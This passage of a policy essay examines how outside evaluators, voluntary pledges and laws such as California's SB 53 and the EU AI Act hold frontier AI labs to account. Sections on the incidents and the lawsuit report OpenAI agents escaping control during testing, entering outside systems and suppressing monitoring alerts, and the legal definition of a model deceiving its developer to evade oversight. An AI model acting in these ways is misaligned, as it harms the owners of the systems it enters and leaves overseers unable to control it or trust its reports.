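| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | OpenAI | OpenAI offers money or credits; some testers decline | Testers choose methods; OpenAI decides access | OpenAI approves in writing, with exceptions in some contracts | OpenAI |
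| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's own funders | METR, apart from restricted material | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can challenge | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Unclear; the two have other business together | Still under discussion in September | Narrower rights than METR's | Anthropic |
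| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer pay | Four agreed claims | Apollo, subject to redactions and confirmation of staff remarks | OpenAI; planned for four months |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | METR's own funders | METR, within one training run | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer pay | OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce, but not on internal-only models | OpenAI; planned for six weeks |
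| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer pay | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire publishes some findings, after redactions | OpenAI |

The first and last columns hardly vary. Evaluators have gained some freedom to publish, but the labs still decide who gets access and own the computers and buildings. METR's terms at Anthropic are the best in the table, but even those depend on Anthropic continuing to offer them.

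### The September pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring evaluators in, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" under those conditions, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

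Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and, in many cases, on who joined their teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its criticism. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but it still welcomed them as valuable work by credible groups that OpenAI invited voluntarily.

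OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking key safety claims. In its announcement, the company tied the programme to the White House accord rather than to Altman's pledge, according to ITPro.

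Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor may have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. That may be enough to answer a specific technical question, but an employee in a similar job can also read internal discussions and ask colleagues what went wrong last month. OpenAI has started a useful pilot, but it hasn't yet done what Altman promised.

### Funders and future invitations

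METR has said that it does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. With that much money it can afford to lose a client, which is an advantage over a small firm that depends on each contract.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry through wealthy funders and people who move between organisations. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

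These links don't show that anyone has softened a finding. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned it at a lab or from someone who worked at one, so a ban on past connections would exclude many of the qualified people. A link between METR and Transluce gives neither of them a reason to favour OpenAI, but if both approve of something, their opinions aren't entirely independent.

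In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules don't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister, still at the lab, offers him a much better-paid job halfway through the evaluation. The example is extreme, but the forum could easily close that gap by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait before accepting them.

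Disclosure rules cannaddress his other objection, that an evaluator may go easy on a lab to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has a relationship to protect, having published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports alone between October 2025 and November 2026. But in May 2026 it found that Anthropic's published evidence did not adequately support one of its main conclusions, and five months later Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any evaluator. That is encouraging, although METR had agreed with the conclusion. Nobody yet knows how a lab would treat an evaluator that told it to withdraw a profitable model.

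### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic. He says large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents. He expects them to spend much of their time keeping up and to leave some things unread.

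Anthropic could narrow the gap between METR and a bank examiner by admitting more people, but the larger difference is who sends them. A bank examiner works for a public authority, which can order the bank to change its practices. The law obliges the bank to cooperate, and the bank can't choose a different examiner or ask this one to leave. METR has none of that power because it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

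METR does, however, have more freedom to publish than bank examiners do. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. METR can tell the public what it found, which is its only way to put pressure on the company.

Bak-Coleman suggests that embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where American power plants have resident inspectors. Resident inspection is a better model for what the labs say they want. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has legal powers over the plants and publishes most of its inspection reports.

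### Researchers nobody invited

Outside evaluators without an invitation from the lab can test a closed model only as customers, and labs' terms of service generally forbid customers from bypassing safeguards. A researcher who bypasses safeguards to test whether they work may lose their account or, in principle, be sued.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a lab promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. Because a researcher's prompts can look like an attacker's, they suggest that labs could offer a fair appeal after a suspension, or that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers on the labs' behalf, in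 which case labs would no longer choose who evaluates them.

Labs have adopted the legal protection more readily than the technical one. Several already promised it to people looking for ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Labs also pay bounties for jailbreaks, but these can carry the same restrictions as a contract. For its 2025 bounties on biological safeguards, OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, chose the participants, and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

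Even a complete safe harbour would give researchers no more access than any other customer has. A graduate student could publish an embarrassing jailbreak without asking the lab first, but could not examine a training run or a model that the lab uses only internally.

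## Whether commitments are kept, and what the law requires

Labs set most of the terms on which outsiders examine them, so much of that scrutiny depends on how binding the labs' own promises are. That depends partly on who can change a promise and what happens to a company that breaks it.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | OpenAI's expectation, in its 2018 Charter, that sharing safety research would become more important | The company, at any time | Very little, since nobody can say what would count as a breach |
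| Voluntary pledge | The commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 | Each company can withdraw | Criticism, and perhaps less trust from governments |
| Company policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, though it may have to publish the change | Criticism; in California, possibly a fine |
| Legal duty | Publishing a safety framework under California's SB 53 | Legislators | Fines or court orders |

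Company commitments and legal requirements overlap. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which makes those frameworks close to legal duties. A company can also be liable under ordinary consumer law if a court finds its public promise deceptive.

### What the companies promised

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

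The wording below comes from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the long extracts from the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
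|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | "public transparency on the implementation", with exceptions | A board committee will "receive reports" |
| Outside testing | Red-teaming, "including drawing on independent domain experts" | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess risks | Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" |
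| Sharing research | Advance safety research and join a "forum or mechanism" for shared standards | "work toward information sharing" | Meet to "establish standards and best practices" |

None of these is a clear promise to publish safety research. A company could do the research, discuss it with other labs and keep the results from everyone else.

The promises on reporting also leave companies a lot of discretion. The first seven signatories of the 2023 commitments, including OpenAI, limited them to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in 2025, which broke the pledge if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant the date of release. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and each company judges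 that for itself. A company can also satisfy the clause on outside testing by stating that it involves no outsiders.

The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the companies hadn't said who would audit their technology or hold them accountable. The 2026 accord only partly fills this gap. Its signatories promise an outside auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the extracts contain no promise to publish them.

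Regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. So the cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019 carries a legal risk.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

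Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently answered each question for all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

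The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Companies did best on disclosures that help sell a product. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. OpenAI had the top score but didn't get the point for reporting its model's limitations.

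The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent. Its results for individual companies fit the lower figure. Three companies scored two points out of three, which leaves one point each for the remaining two. The total is therefore eight points out of 48, or 17 per cent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its word. Suppose one company keeps 24 of the 30 promises but publicly documents only 15, while another keeps 18 and documents them all. The first scores 50 per cent and the second 60, though the first kept more promises. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and some have a good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. Wang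 and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators with public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

Scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company gets the same score for something it would have done anyway.

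### Scoring the safety frameworks

In Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that existed by December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

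Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The difficulty of the subject therefore can't fully explain the low marks, because other labs had already committed to much of what was missing.

Many of the frameworks would be hard to break because companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would decide. Some measured their own risk against what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

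Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal that three of them helped write. The criteria are demanding, and the proposal borrows methods from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. The study covers only what companies wrote down, not what they do.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover practice as well. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used public material and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic got 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both C). Meta got a D+, Z.AI and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

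The index found that at least one company, Z.AI, had plainly failed to do what it promised. The company signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but had published no safety framework more than a year after the deadline. The institute also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

The letter grades deserve less weight than findings like these. Reviewers chose how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out why a company got a C rather than a C+. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. That could mean that more open companies are safer, or that companies get better grades when they supply more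 of the evidence.

The evidence also ended before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, although that breach happened within three weeks of the cut-off. An index based on public information can't lower a company's score for an incident the company hasn't found or disclosed.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals for Anthropic's safety work, and the periodic risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

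Anthropic gave mainly competitive reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that a single company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

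The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and one reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but ranked the company first for safety frameworks in the same report.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a lab that is careful alone may fall behind one that rushes. For the same reason, a promise to pause whatever the consequences may never have been very believable. A company that admits this is more honest than one that leaves the promise on its website while expecting to drop it later.

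But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the promise, which was meant in large part to bind the company despite that pressure. The new condition is also hard to check, because outsiders can't tell how large Anthropic's lead is or how large it would have to be. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about later calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for an option to slow down or pause. Neither company said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

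In the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and the other signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, and they made no exception for a close race with competitors. But the document also lets companies change their approach to all eight of its paragraphs if they publish their reasons. On a literal reading, Anthropic may therefore have kept its Seoul commitments while dropping the most demanding part.

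Outsiders can check the risk reports in a way they couldn't check the old pledge to pause, which applied to circumstances that hadn't arisen. METR, for example, could find a weak argument in one of the reports and say so. The reports can't replace the pledge, however, because a reader who shows that a risk is higher than Anthropic claims may no longer have any promise to hold the company to.

### California's SB 53

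California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

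Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main disclosures.

| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year; important changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| A report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
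| A summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

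SB 53 would have made it riskier for companies to publish some of their 2025 system cards late. A developer now risks a fine if it publishes the main report on a new frontier model three weeks after release. It also can't decide for itself that a model isn't "frontier", because the law sets a threshold for computing power. But labs rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the public usually can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

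*California SB 53* (2025) doesn't require outside testing. It requires a large developer to state how far it involved outside evaluators, and the developer may state that it involved none. The California Legislature seems to have recognized the law's limits. It wrote that the aim was more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Behaviour that injures nobody counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it under this law, even though a model had entered a government's computer system.

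### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

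Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires safety audits, so companies can no longer just vouch for their own compliance. Crowell & Moring report that California signed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. These measures could be more useful than another disclosure requirement if the auditors are competent and independent of the companies they audit.

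The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All developers of these models must publish a summary of the training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is far more likely to influence a decision than California's maximum of $1 million.

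Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally before a model's release, a detailed report on its risks. They must report the most urgent incidents within two days and others within five to 15 days. They must also bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

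### Redactions and internal use

Under these laws, governments receive much more information than the public does. The EU code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California exempts the reports on internal use and on incidents from requests under its public records law. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, which may reveal a trend but not which lab is responsible.

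California also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than an unexplained redaction, but the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

The quarterly summaries on internal use are probably the most valuable part of SB 53, because they cover a stage that outsiders otherwise learn about only when something goes wrong. The framework must also explain how the developer manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The summaries' weakness is that the developer summarizes its own assessment, so the official who receives one needs the expertise to notice what it leaves out. The EU's rules are less clear on internal use, because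 they apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and a model that never leaves the lab may fall outside them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena around the start of October, which *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

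The state brings both claims under general laws that long predate SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also claims that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents.

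OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. He cited its technical reports, the independent investigations, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misbehaviour. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), he said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

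The two accounts of OpenAI's openness are at least partly compatible, because a company can publish long reports on some incidents and still not answer an investigator's questions about others.

Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the "80 known incidents" in Bonta's statement are not confirmed cyberattacks but cases in which, according to the complaint, the company told his office it had lost control of agents during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

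The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement, or every person who saw one, which would make the total far larger. The court orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

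### Whether the law sets a floor or a ceiling

Some evidence suggests that legal duties increase disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law had an effect, though the companies might have revised these documents anyway. The institute still found the frameworks weak. The gain in disclosure is clearer for the risks of internal use, because no company had regularly sent California summaries of them before.

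Some companies also do more than the law requires. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its internal use of models, although SB 53 requires only a confidential summary. OpenAI's target of six business days for simple cases of misbehaviour is shorter than California's 15-day limit, and applies to many incidents the law doesn't cover. But both companies are under unusual scrutiny, and a smaller lab that nobody is investigating has less reason to exceed the minimum.

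The danger of a ceiling is greatest when a company can be punished for breaking rules it wrote itself. Suppose one lab promises in its framework to test every internal model once a month, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test every six weeks, the first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second has done nothing wrong. A cautious lawyer would advise the first lab to adopt the second's wording. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found mostly predates SB 53, but the law may make it harder to remove.

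The suit against OpenAI could have a similar effect on voluntary reports. If other labs conclude that OpenAI supplied the evidence against itself, they may search less thoroughly for past incidents or publish less about the ones they find. That would be harmful, but exempting a company from liability for anything it discloses would be worse, because people harmed by its models would have no remedy. Courts and regulators could instead reduce penalties for prompt, complete reports and increase them for concealment.

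Legislators could themselves set the minimum content of the frameworks, including how often a lab must test and which results require it to stop. The EU's code already does some of this. The rules would need frequent revision as models change, and a bad rule would affect every lab at once, but a company could no longer protect itself by promising less.
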